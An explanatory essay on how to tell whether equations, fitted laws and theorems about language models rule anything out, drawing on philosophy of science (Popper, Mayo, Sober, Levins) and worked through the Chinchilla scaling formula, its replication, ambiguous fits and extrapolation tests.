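# When formal models of language model behaviour add real predictive content

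## What an equation, a fitted law or a theorem can rule out

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

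Researchers often express their findings about language models mathematically, as curves that relate a system's size to the quality of its predictions, equations for how often it will solve a problem in a hundred attempts, or theorems about what no training method could achieve. A formal model is an equation, set of equations or theorem offered as a description of how language models behave. Its predictive content is the set of possible observations that it rules out before anyone makes them. Some formal models rule out a great deal, while others rule out nothing because they restate a definition or have so many adjustable numbers that they would have fitted any result. The two kinds can look much the same in print, since both can include a curve that closely fits the data.

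### Loss, compute and benchmark scores

The probability that a language model gives to a whole passage is a product, with one factor per token:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The factors depend on the language model's weights, which are numbers stored inside it. The model size is the number of weights, often many billions. Training runs the model over a huge amount of text and adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability.

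Training loss measures how far this has got. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model gave to the token that followed:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If a model assigns a probability of 1/8 to every token that actually comes next, its loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. Raising that probability to 1/4 improves the loss to about 1.39. The loss can never fall below zero, because no probability exceeds 1.

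Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The usual designs need roughly six operations per weight per token of training text, so doubling either the model size or the amount of text doubles the compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a benchmark score is usually the share that the language model gets right. Scores are noisier than losses. A language model that gets half of all questions of some type right will score between about 40 and 60 on a random hundred of them about 19 times in 20.

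### Fitting a curve

To produce a fitted law, a researcher chooses a form of equation and finds the coefficients (its adjustable numbers) that bring it closest to the data, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors. A common form is the power law, y = a·x^b, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Three language models, trained with compute C of 1, 10 and 100 in arbitrary units, reach losses of 4.00, 3.20 and 2.60. Three forms of equation fit these losses closely.

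| Form | Fitted equation | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | | 4.00 | 3.20 | 2.60 | ? |
| Power law | 3.994·C^−0.094 | 3.99 | 3.22 | 2.59 | 1.09 |
| Power law with a floor | 0.8 + 3.2·C^−0.125 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 2.60 | 1.37 |
| Straight line in log C | 3.967 − 0.7·log₁₀C | 3.97 | 3.27 | 2.57 | −0.23 |

All three fits are within 0.07 of every measurement. The last column shows their extrapolations, which are predictions outside the range of the fitted data, and these differ. The straight line predicts a negative loss, which is impossible by definition, so we can reject it for large C without running an experiment. The three measurements provide very little basis for choosing between the other two.

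The fit puts the floor, the level below which no amount of compute will push the loss, at 0.8. If the third measurement had been 2.56 instead of 2.60, the same fit would have put the floor at zero, and at 2.64 it would have put it at 1.33. The floor is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the available data can't pin it down to one value or a narrow range, even though the curve passes through every point.

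### Four kinds of statement

An identity is true by definition or by algebra. For example, researchers define perplexity, another common measure of a language model, as e raised to the loss, so a model with a loss of 2.08 must have a perplexity of about 8. Plotting perplexity against loss for a hundred language models would produce a perfect curve, but it would add no information about the models beyond their losses.

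Other identities are harder to spot. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, splits the change in a trait's average over one generation into two parts. One part comes from the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring, the other from differences between parents and their offspring. The split holds in any population, even one where survival is random. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* classes it as a simple statistical identity and argues that its parts acquire a causal meaning only with substantive assumptions about causal structure. In a cruder case, fitted-ratio circularity, a researcher estimates a ratio from two measured quantities, uses it to recover one of them, and presents the result as a prediction.

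A fitted law has a form that someone chose and coefficients that someone estimated. A simple example would be "loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.094". The best-known real example is the Chinchilla formula, which gives training loss from model size and the amount of training text. Such a law can be proved wrong, which is a merit, but it doesn't explain why loss should behave this way.

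A mechanism describes the process that produces the numbers. A simple example is that a language model either knows the answer to a multiple-choice question or guesses at random among the options. If it knows a share k of the answers, its score with four options will be k + (1 − k)/4, which is 70% for k = 0.6. The mechanism also predicts that on a test nobody has run yet, with ten options per question, the score should drop to 64%.

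A theorem's conclusion holds whenever its assumptions do. If text comes from a fixed random source, no language model can have an expected loss below the entropy of that source, which is the average unpredictability of its tokens. An experiment could show that some real body of text does not come from a fixed random source, but it could not refute the theorem. The philosopher Sober points out that models in biology generally have this if/then form. They describe what will happen in a system that meets certain conditions, but leave open when, where or how often any system in nature meets them.

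A reader cannot tell from the symbols alone which kind of equation they are looking at. With the guessing equation, a researcher who knows only the four-option score can solve for k, and every score from 25% to 100% has a k that fits it. Used this way, the equation is an identity that converts one number into another. It becomes a claim about the world when the researcher gets k from another source or applies the same k to the ten-option test.

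### What a theory forbids

The idea that a theory's standing depends on what it rules out comes mainly from Karl Popper. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled that in Vienna in 1919, admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler saw confirmation of their theories in every newspaper and every patient. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler, who had not seen the child, explained the case easily.

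Popper then made up two cases. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save a child. Adler's theory explains both men by a need to prove something to themselves, the first that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that the theory couldn't explain, and he came to regard this apparent strength as its weakness.

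Popper's contrasting example was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun's edge should look slightly displaced in photographs taken during an eclipse. If the photographs from the 1919 expeditions had shown no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain outcomes, and that a theory is better the more it rules out.

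According to a footnote in the lecture, classical physics also gives about half of Einstein's deflection if light behaves like a stream of projectiles. Only the size of the shift could therefore distinguish the two theories, and Einstein's figure was 1.75 arcseconds. The older theory served as a baseline, a simpler rule that a formal model must predict more accurately than to show its worth.

Some claims rule out more than others. "Loss falls as compute grows" rules out only a loss that rises or stays the same. "The power law in the table holds to within 0.02 up to a million units of compute" rules out every loss at a million units except those between 1.07 and 1.11. The second claim is much more likely to be false, but it would be far more useful if it survived testing.

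Popper's test needs two changes before it will work on noisy measurements. No fitted law passes exactly through new data, so somebody has to decide beforehand how large a miss counts as failure. The test must also give weight to successful predictions, because Popper gave them almost none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that Popper held that no evidence could show a theory to be even probable; a theory that survives its tests is accepted only tentatively, until it fails one. An engineer deciding whether to spend money on the strength of an extrapolation wants to know how much the earlier successes count for.

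### Prediction and accommodation

Accommodation means fitting data already in hand, while prediction concerns data that played no part in the fit. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether prediction deserves more credit. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction imaginary, because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason is what supports the hypothesis.

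A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why the quarrel persists. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, repeats the irregular sequence of results, and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another predicts the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory, and the same evidence agrees with it. Almost everyone would trust the second person's prediction for toss 100. Maher's explanation is that this person very probably has a reliable method, since someone guessing would get all 99 right with a probability of (1/2)^99.

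Marc Lange altered the story so that the tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. The predictor's advantage then almost disappears, because anyone can see a pattern that connects the tosses. Timing therefore seems to matter mostly as a clue to whether such a pattern exists.

Data can sometimes support a hypothesis built to fit them, although some philosophers have held that they never can. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn with black and white tickets in unknown proportion. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and infers that the share of black in the urn is close to the share in the draws. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it came from them, because nobody doubts the background model, in which every draw has the same chance of coming up black.

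John Worrall's account of when data support a theory applies almost unchanged to fitted laws. In the wave theory of light, each colour has a wavelength, but the theory does not specify its value. A physicist can shine sodium light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright and dark bands, and compute the wavelength from it. The bands support that value, assuming light is a wave, but they do not support the wave theory itself, because the physicist assumed it to compute the wavelength. A later experiment, with the wavelength already fixed, can support both the value and the theory.

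In the invented example, the three losses support an exponent of −0.094 if there is already reason to believe in a power law. They provide little evidence about whether a power law is the right form, but a fourth measurement could help test that.

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) trace the danger of accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already in hand, to overfitting. Measurements contain a regular part and a random part, and a flexible enough curve will follow the random part too. It then fits the existing data better than the true curve would, but fits new data worse. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when researchers fail to guard against this risk.

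In their illustration, two scientists have the same data. Penny builds a theory on the first portion and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees all the data before she builds hers. If an outsider can see both theories and compute how well each balances fit against simplicity, knowing how they were built adds nothing. If the outsider can't see how they were built, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and Annie has no comparable evidence.

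The balance itself has a formula. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought it into philosophy in 1994 from the work of the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. For a form of equation with k coefficients, an estimate of how well it will predict new data of the same sort is

ln P(data | best-fitting curve of that form) − k

The first term rewards fit, and the second subtracts one unit per coefficient. Suppose the measurements in the invented example have a random error of 0.02. The power law with a floor passes through every point. The plain power law misses slightly and loses 0.5 on the first term, but it has one fewer coefficient and so loses 1 less on the second, which gives it the better score. If the error is only 0.01, the same small misses lower the first term by 2, and the law with a floor scores better. Three points are far too few to trust the formula, and other criteria subtract a different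 amount per coefficient, but the arithmetic shows that choosing between the two forms requires knowing the noise. The score is also an estimate for data of the same sort, so it is a poor guide to a language model a thousand times larger.

Counting coefficients can also be abused. A researcher could find the best curve in a very flexible family, treat its fitted coefficients as fixed constants, and present an equation with k = 0, which would fit very well and incur no penalty. Forster and Sober recognised this problem themselves. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* attributes it to breaking the rule that trading fit against simplicity gives sensible results only among candidates that one has some positive reason, independent of the current data, to consider. The number of coefficients in an equation is therefore a weaker guide than how they were obtained.

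The practical remedy is a held-out test, which compares the equation with data that influenced neither its form nor its coefficients. People tend to forget the requirement about form. A team has not run a held-out test if it studies all its results, chooses a power law because it looks right, and then hides the last point only while estimating the exponent. Held-out tests have their own weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a recent argument by Dellsen that someone who has already announced a prediction has a motive to manipulate the data until they agree with it.

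### How much a good fit should persuade

Roberts and Pashler (2000) argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a theory with adjustable coefficients should not gain credence merely because it fits data closely. They wrote that a reader also needs three other pieces of information.

How much a good fit supports a theory depends on three things. The first is how many possible results the theory rules out. The guessing equation with k left free can match any four-option score above 25%, so matching such a score doesn't support it. The second is how variable the data are, which affects how firmly they rule out the results the theory rules out. On a benchmark of a hundred questions, the data will usually be compatible with both a theory that predicts a score of 50 and a rival that predicts 55. The third is how likely other results were. Even if the theory is strict and the measurements are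 exact, a match adds little support when no plausible result would have contradicted the theory. For example, anyone can predict that a language model with a hundred times the compute will have a lower loss.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo combines these concerns into one condition. A test of a hypothesis is more severe the more likely the hypothesis would be to fail it if the hypothesis were false. A hypothesis built from the data can still pass a severe test. Mayo's example, again from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a teacher who calculates the average exam score of a class and reports the result. The reported average was bound to fit the scores because it was calculated from them, but a false average would not have fit.

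Searching does violate the condition. A study that Leslie Kish discussed in 1959 compared many features of infant care, such as nursing and weaning, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs, some high correlations were likely to arise by chance. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A researcher who tries twenty forms of equation and publishes the one that fits has the same problem.

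In the nineteenth century, C. S. Peirce devised a way to check whether a formula fits its data only by chance. The chemist Playfair had found a formula linking the specific gravity of elements to their atomic weight, adjusting it where necessary. Peirce paired each element's specific gravity with the atomic weight of a different element, so that any agreement had to be accidental, and the formula worked about as often as before. Few tests of an equation take so little work, and anyone with the data can run this one.

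Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo's definition of severity shifts between the exam case and the infant-care case. Mayo replied that both versions express one idea. A deeper dispute is whether the search should count at all. Many statisticians compare hypotheses by the Bayes factor, the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Mayo (2025) stresses that this ratio doesn't depend on how the investigators collected the data, for instance whether they kept going until they liked the result. The critics she is answering agree but don't consider this a defect, and a Bayesian can reply that the evidence lies in the data, not in the investigators' plans.

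Mayo's side has the stronger argument for readers of papers on language models. These readers rarely know all the alternatives, and they need to know how many curves the researchers tried before the one they published.

### What formal models do besides predict

So far the standard has been prediction, and much respectable science would do poorly by it. The ecologist Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that nobody can maximise generality, realism and precision at once. Fishery biologists give up generality to make exact forecasts for one stock of fish. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism and write exact equations for idealised organisms. Levins preferred to give up precision and accept comparative conclusions, such as that there will be more of one thing than another.

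Such conclusions rule out less than a numerical prediction does. To make them trustworthy, Levins derived the same result from several models with different false assumptions. If the models agree, the result probably does not depend on any one of those assumptions, or as Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, three separate models implied that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of conditions.

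A counterexample in the same paper is more instructive for anyone who reads equations. The standard equation for a population x with growth rate r and a ceiling K is

dx/dt = r·x·(K − x)/K

Biologists had derived from this and related equations that faster-growing species have smaller average populations. This follows because r speeds up not only the climb when x is below K but also the crash when x is above it, a role nobody had intended for r. If the equation also includes a term −p·x for deaths from outside causes, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r, so a modest change of assumption reverses the conclusion. Levins called the theorem interesting but fragile, and would not assert it as a fact of biology.

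Steven Orzack and Sober later objected that generality, realism and precision cannot always vary independently, so there is no necessary trade-off between them. Odenbaugh argues in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* that this objection fails against the thesis Levins held. Levins complained in a reply that Orzack and Sober had turned his remarks about tendencies in model building into a classification of models. None of these arguments affects the case for robust results.

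Formal models also define measurements. Levins wanted a number for how widely a species spreads over its habitats, and found two formulas that met the requirements. If p is the share of the species in each habitat, one formula defines the breadth B by log B = −Σ p·log p, which is also the formula for perplexity, and the other by 1/B = Σ p². The formulas ranked two species of fruit fly from Puerto Rico in opposite orders. *Drosophila melanogaster* had a greater breadth than a species labelled X6 by the first formula (14.4 against 13.9) and a smaller one by the second (10.5 against 12.0). Neither formula is more correct than the other, but one may lead to better predictions, and that was one of the grounds on which Levins proposed to choose between them.

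Sober argues more strongly for explanation, using R. A. Fisher's account of why so many species have equal numbers of males and females. Every grandchild has one mother and one father. If a generation contains 100 sons and 50 daughters, and they produce 300 young, each daughter has six on average and each son three. Parents who had daughters therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency to have daughters spreads until the numbers are even. Given random mating and heritable differences in the mix of sons and daughters, the conclusion follows mathematically. If some species settled at three females to one male, Fisher's reasoning would still be valid, and biologists would ask which of the conditions had failed.

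Elgin and Sober (2014) argue in *Causal, A Priori True, and Explanatory* that such statements can be known to be true without observation and still describe causes and explain. Marc Lange and Alexander Rosenberg had granted that there are causal truths of this sort but thought them only minimally causal. Their example was a mother who cannot divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children without cutting any. They said that the numbers explain her failure, but that the explanation is not causal because no one could have succeeded. Elgin and Sober reply that Lange and Rosenberg have conceded that the statement about the strawberries names causes, so it is odd to deny that the explanation is causal. They add that most of biology is less rigid, because a trait can favour an outcome without guaranteeing it.

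Whatever counts as causal, people can use an irrefutable theorem to explain why something happens. To predict that they will observe it, they must also claim that the theorem's conditions hold in the case at hand, and observation can contradict that claim.

A failed prediction doesn't refute a theory as clearly as Popper's eclipse story suggests, because every test also relies on other assumptions. The Psychonomic Society's *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology* gives an example. Someone tests the theory that coffee makes people alert by having them play a game, and the coffee drinkers do worse because coffee also makes some of them jittery. Many people would keep the theory and blame the game. When a fitted law mispredicts a benchmark score, researchers can likewise blame the wording of the questions, a fault in the training run, or test answers that leaked into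 the training text, and any of these may be the real cause.

Even the 1919 eclipse test required this kind of judgement. One of its three sets of results appeared to contradict Einstein, and the astronomers set it aside because they judged that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks this was proper, since the evidence about the mirror had itself passed a severe test, but Robert Hudson has questioned whether the damage was so well established. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed telling honest repairs from evasions by asking whether the repaired theory predicts anything new. For example, if leaked answers inflated a model's score, the score should fall on a fresh set of questions. A researcher who blames leaked answers but declines to write new questions is saving the law by giving up predictive content.

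### Five questions for any paper

1. What result would contradict this? The answer should be an observation that somebody could make, with a size attached: how far from the curve, at what compute, on which benchmark. If no answer exists, the statement is an identity or a theorem, and the thing to examine is the definition or the assumptions.

2. Where did each coefficient come from? It may come from a separate measurement, from the same data that the curve is supposed to explain, or from a constant that an earlier paper fitted to similar data. A short equation can hide a long search.

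3. Did the researchers test it on data they had not used in the fit? The form of the equation counts here as well as its coefficients, and a test inside the range of the old data is a much easier one than a test beyond it.

4. Which baseline did it beat? "The next result will equal the last one" is a baseline, and so is a straight line through the two latest points. Shuffled data, as in Peirce's check, make another. An equation that predicts well but no better than these has not earned its extra symbols.

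5. Would a rival form fit equally well and predict something else? In the invented example two curves within 0.02 of each other over all the data gave losses of 1.09 and 1.37 at a million units of compute. Where that happens, the extrapolation rests on the choice of form, and the researcher needs a reason for the choice that the fit cannot supply.

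## The Chinchilla formula for training loss

A laboratory about to train a large language model usually knows its compute budget in advance, from the number of chips it has and how long it can use them. It can spend that budget on a larger model trained on less text or a smaller model trained on more, but it rarely has enough compute to try both. Researchers therefore train many small models, fit a formula to their losses and use it to predict the losses of larger models.

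In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss followed power laws in model size, amount of training text and compute. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. When only model size limited performance, doubling the size cut the loss by about 5%. They recommended using most of any increase in compute to train larger models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted a different formula to more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and made a different recommendation. The formula is named after Chinchilla, the language model they trained to test that recommendation.

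### Three terms

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the training loss, N is the model size and D is the number of tokens of training text. The other five letters are coefficients.

E is the lowest possible loss, which according to Hoffmann and colleagues should correspond to the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N weights, even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps.

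The fitted values are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its size term is 406.4/(7×10¹⁰)^0.3392, or 0.085, and its text term is 410.7/(1.4×10¹²)^0.2849, or 0.142. Adding the floor, E, gives a loss of 1.92, nearly nine tenths of which is the floor. Doubling the size would lower the loss by about 0.018, and doubling the text would lower it by about 0.025.

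To find the five coefficients, the team compared the logarithm of each measured loss with the logarithm of the formula's prediction. They used the Huber penalty, which squares small differences but grows only in proportion to large ones, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. A search routine then adjusted the coefficients to lower the total penalty. Because such a routine can get stuck in a local minimum, they ran it from a grid of starting points and kept the best result.

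### Splitting a compute budget

Compute C is roughly 6·N·D, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to read less text. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At that point, making the model 1% bigger gains exactly as much as reading 1% less text loses. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^b

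with a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponents a and b always add up to 1. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and a hundredfold budget should go to a model ten times larger that reads ten times more text.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated a in two ways that do not use the formula. First, they used the training curves of all their runs to find the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, which gave a = 0.50. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the best size, which gave a = 0.49. The formula gave a = 0.46. All three estimates imply that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate.

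Kaplan and colleagues had estimated a at 0.73, which implies that 100 times more compute should go to a model 29 times larger, trained on only 3.5 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Trainers usually lower it gradually until the end of the run, and Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was meant to end there, so Kaplan's team overestimated the loss from shorter training. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million weights, and the best size does not follow exactly the same power law for small models as for large ones.

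*(Mis)Fitting*, a survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), reports that Porian and colleagues later reproduced both exponents by changing the learning-rate schedule, the rule for which weights count towards model size and a few other training settings. The exponents differed because the experiments were run differently, and this could not have been detected from how well either paper's curves fit its data.

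### What the formula rules out

The form of the equation has consequences that hold for any values of the coefficients. Because it simply adds the size term to the text term, the benefit of a bigger model cannot depend on how much text it reads. With the coefficients above, going from 1 billion to 10 billion weights must lower the loss by about 0.20, whether the models read 20 billion tokens or 2 trillion. Kaplan's combined formula is

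L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

in which size and text interact. With the coefficients that Kaplan and colleagues published, the same step in size is worth 0.23 on 20 billion tokens and 0.38 on 2 trillion. Four training runs could therefore tell the two forms apart.

The Chinchilla form also rules out sudden drops in loss, any loss below E, and more than one best model size for a given budget. It is compatible with Kaplan's advice, because the exponent a can take any value between 0 and 1 and would be 0.73 if β were 2.7 times α. The recommendation to grow size and text together depends entirely on the estimated coefficients, so errors in those estimates can change it.

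The team tested the recommendation on the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier language model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. They predicted that a model a quarter of that size, trained on more than four times the text, would do better. This was an extrapolation, because Gopher's budget of 5.76×10²³ operations was about 190 times the largest of their nine fixed budgets, 3×10²¹. The model they trained, Chinchilla, beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

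The prediction that a model with 70 billion weights would beat Gopher, which had 280 billion, was risky because Kaplan's advice implied that such a small model was a poor use of the budget. But it tested the general advice to use a smaller model much more than it tested the formula. The formula recommended 40 billion weights for Gopher's budget, while the team chose 70 billion, which was closer to what the other two methods recommended. Beating Gopher doesn't show whether 70 billion is better than 40 billion. Task scores also test the formula only indirectly, because it predicts loss, and predicting scores from loss takes further formulas.

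### The replication

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They took the data from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, which was a vector graphic, a file that stores the position and colour of every dot. They read each run's model size and compute from the dot's position, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the colour. They recovered 245 runs and kept 240, leaving out five whose models were trained on very little text for their size. Those five had unusually high losses and were the only runs that the formula fitted badly.

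Their coefficients differ from the original ones and give different results. The lower half of the table shows the results of putting each set into the formula.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
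| Exponent a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |
| Chinchilla's size term | 0.085 | 0.081 | |
| Chinchilla's text term | 0.142 | 0.075 | |
| Chinchilla's loss | 1.92 | 1.97 | |
| Best size on Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion | |
| Tokens per weight at that size | 59 | 18 | |

Much of the original formula's error came from rounding. The body of the Chinchilla paper gives β as 0.28, while comments in the paper's source file give 0.2849. Because β is an exponent on the number of training tokens, this small difference makes the text term 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. Using the more precise figures from the source file closes most of the gap between the original formula and the data.

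The remaining gap came from the search routine, which had stopped too early. The Chinchilla team had averaged the penalties over all their runs when they should have summed them. Averaging over hundreds of runs makes each improvement hundreds of times smaller, and the routine stops once improvements are small enough. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake.

The same fault produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval. Researchers can measure the uncertainty in a by drawing a random sample from their own runs, allowing repeats, fitting the formula again, and doing this many times to see how much a varies. The Chinchilla team reported that a lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues did this 4,000 times and got an interval about 0.05 wide, fifty times as wide as the Chinchilla team's. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval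 fifty times narrower needs 2,500 times as many runs. The wider interval came from 240 runs, so the narrower one would have needed 600,000, but the Chinchilla team had between 400 and 500. Their search had barely moved from its starting point in each refit, so the refits all gave nearly the same value.

Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original coefficients imply about 70 tokens per weight, while theirs imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The ratio from the original coefficients rises with compute, which is why it is 59 at Gopher's budget. At the best split, α times the size term equals β times the text term. With the original coefficients, these products are 0.029 and 0.041 for Chinchilla, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. With the new coefficients, both are 0.028. The corrected formula therefore agrees with Chinchilla's actual design and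 with the Chinchilla team's other two methods.

Following the wrong recommendation would have raised the loss only slightly. By the corrected formula, the best model on Gopher's budget has a loss of 1.974, and a model with 40 billion weights has a loss of 1.978. That difference is equivalent to about 12% of the compute, a significant expense on a large run. But it is far too small for one comparison between two models to reveal, because repeating a training run with a different random starting point can change the loss by more. The curve of loss against model size is nearly flat around its lowest point, so a fit can give accurate losses and still misplace the best size.

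Some coefficients are much less certain than others. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five unusual runs back, *B* rose from 2,085 to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, so it is not identifiable from these data. But *a* stayed at 0.51 and is fairly well determined. The floor, *E*, rose from 1.82 to 1.89. Published estimates of *E* have ranged from 1.69 to 1.89, depending on when a search routine stopped and whether five of the 245 runs were included. They vary too much to treat *E* as a measurement of the entropy of text.

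A later study, Sun and Xiao's *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), removed the doubt left by reading losses from colours. They wrote software that reads the stored coordinates of plotted points, and used it to recover 115 runs from a Chinchilla plot that shows loss on an axis. Their interval for a was about 0.045 wide, with a central estimate near 0.50. They could also reproduce the implausibly narrow interval by starting every refit from the finished fit. These are the same training runs, so the result confirms the statistics but adds no new evidence about language models. For such evidence, Besiroglu and colleagues cite work on Google's PaLM 2 and by the Chinese company DeepSeek that also found roughly equal growth, although DeepSeek's researchers found that better text calls for fewer tokens per weight.

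### Equal fits, different forecasts

Even a properly finished search returns only one set of coefficients, and other sets may fit almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this affects forecasts. They used four collections of training runs: Chinchilla's, one from Meta's Llama 3, one from Apple and one called Delphi. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each in the standard way, from 3,125 starting points, and recorded the misfit, meaning the average penalty. They then looked for other sets of coefficients with the same or lower misfit, and picked the two whose forecasts differed most at 300 times the largest compute in the data.

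All these curves match the data at least as well as the standard fit. But the two extreme curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 in the best of the four collections and 146 in the worst. A gap that large could separate a training run that a laboratory can afford from one that nobody can afford.

Part of this spread comes from poor optimization. If the standard search stops well above the lowest possible misfit, many mediocre curves will fit at least as well as the one it finds. To measure that gap, Mlodozeniec and Frei needed a search with a provable bound on how far its result was from the minimum.

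They rewrote the formula so that raising any coefficient raises the predicted loss for every run in the data. When each coefficient is confined to a range, the predictions at the lowest and highest values bound all the predictions in between, which limits how good any fit in that region could be. Their program discards regions that cannot beat the best fit so far, cuts the others in half and repeats. They used it to show that the misfit of the standard fits was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Better software would therefore rule out some of the curves behind the 14- to 146-fold gaps.

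The rest is real ambiguity, which no software can remove because different curves fit the data about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that this ambiguity can be severe, but only on artificial data. They generated ten points with 2% noise from a curve made of two power laws joined at a bend, which they designed so that several fits would work. Two fits of the simpler law E + A/C^α had misfits within 1% of the minimum and within 0.12% of each other, a difference too small to favor either fit with ten noisy points. At 300 times the range of the data, the two fits differed 75-fold in compute.

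Nobody has shown how much of the gap on the four real collections would remain after a perfect search. Proving it for five coefficients, at a tight enough tolerance, would have taken more compute than was available. Separate evidence suggests that some of the gap would remain. Besiroglu and colleagues ran their search to completion on the Chinchilla data, and their results for a training budget of 10²⁶ operations were still compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight.

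### How well extrapolation has worked

Forecasts from such laws have nonetheless often been accurate. Delphi, one of the four collections, was built to test them. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, Held and colleagues trained 81 small models at seven compute budgets, up to 3.64×10²⁰ operations, and held out seven larger runs of up to 10²³ operations to check the extrapolation. Their 2026 report is titled *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*.

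That success is compatible with the ambiguity, because one curve fitted to the 81 small runs can pass close to the seven large ones even if other curves that fit the 81 equally well would have missed. The large runs can then rule out those other curves, which is a good reason to pay for large runs.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) provide broader evidence in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They gathered losses from 485 language models in more than 40 families. Models in a family share a design and training data but differ in size and in how much text they were trained on. For each family, they hid the largest model, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the others, and compared the forecast with the hidden model's loss. The best error they could typically get was about 4%. Their baseline, which assumed that the hidden model would do no better than the best smaller one, was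 off by 18% on average.

The laws clearly beat that baseline, but it is a weak one. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit would have been harder to beat. The successes include the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, where the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest to within 10%. In the Pythia family, forecasts remained reliable for a model 34 times larger than any in the fit.

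In one experiment, Choshen and colleagues borrowed the size coefficients A and α from another study and estimated only the rest. This worked for OLMo, where models with 1 billion weights predicted the loss of one with 7 billion to within 1%. It failed for OPT's largest model, which has 175 billion weights. The forecast based on a model with 8.7 billion weights was off by 37%, and the one based on a model with 30 billion was still off by 15%.

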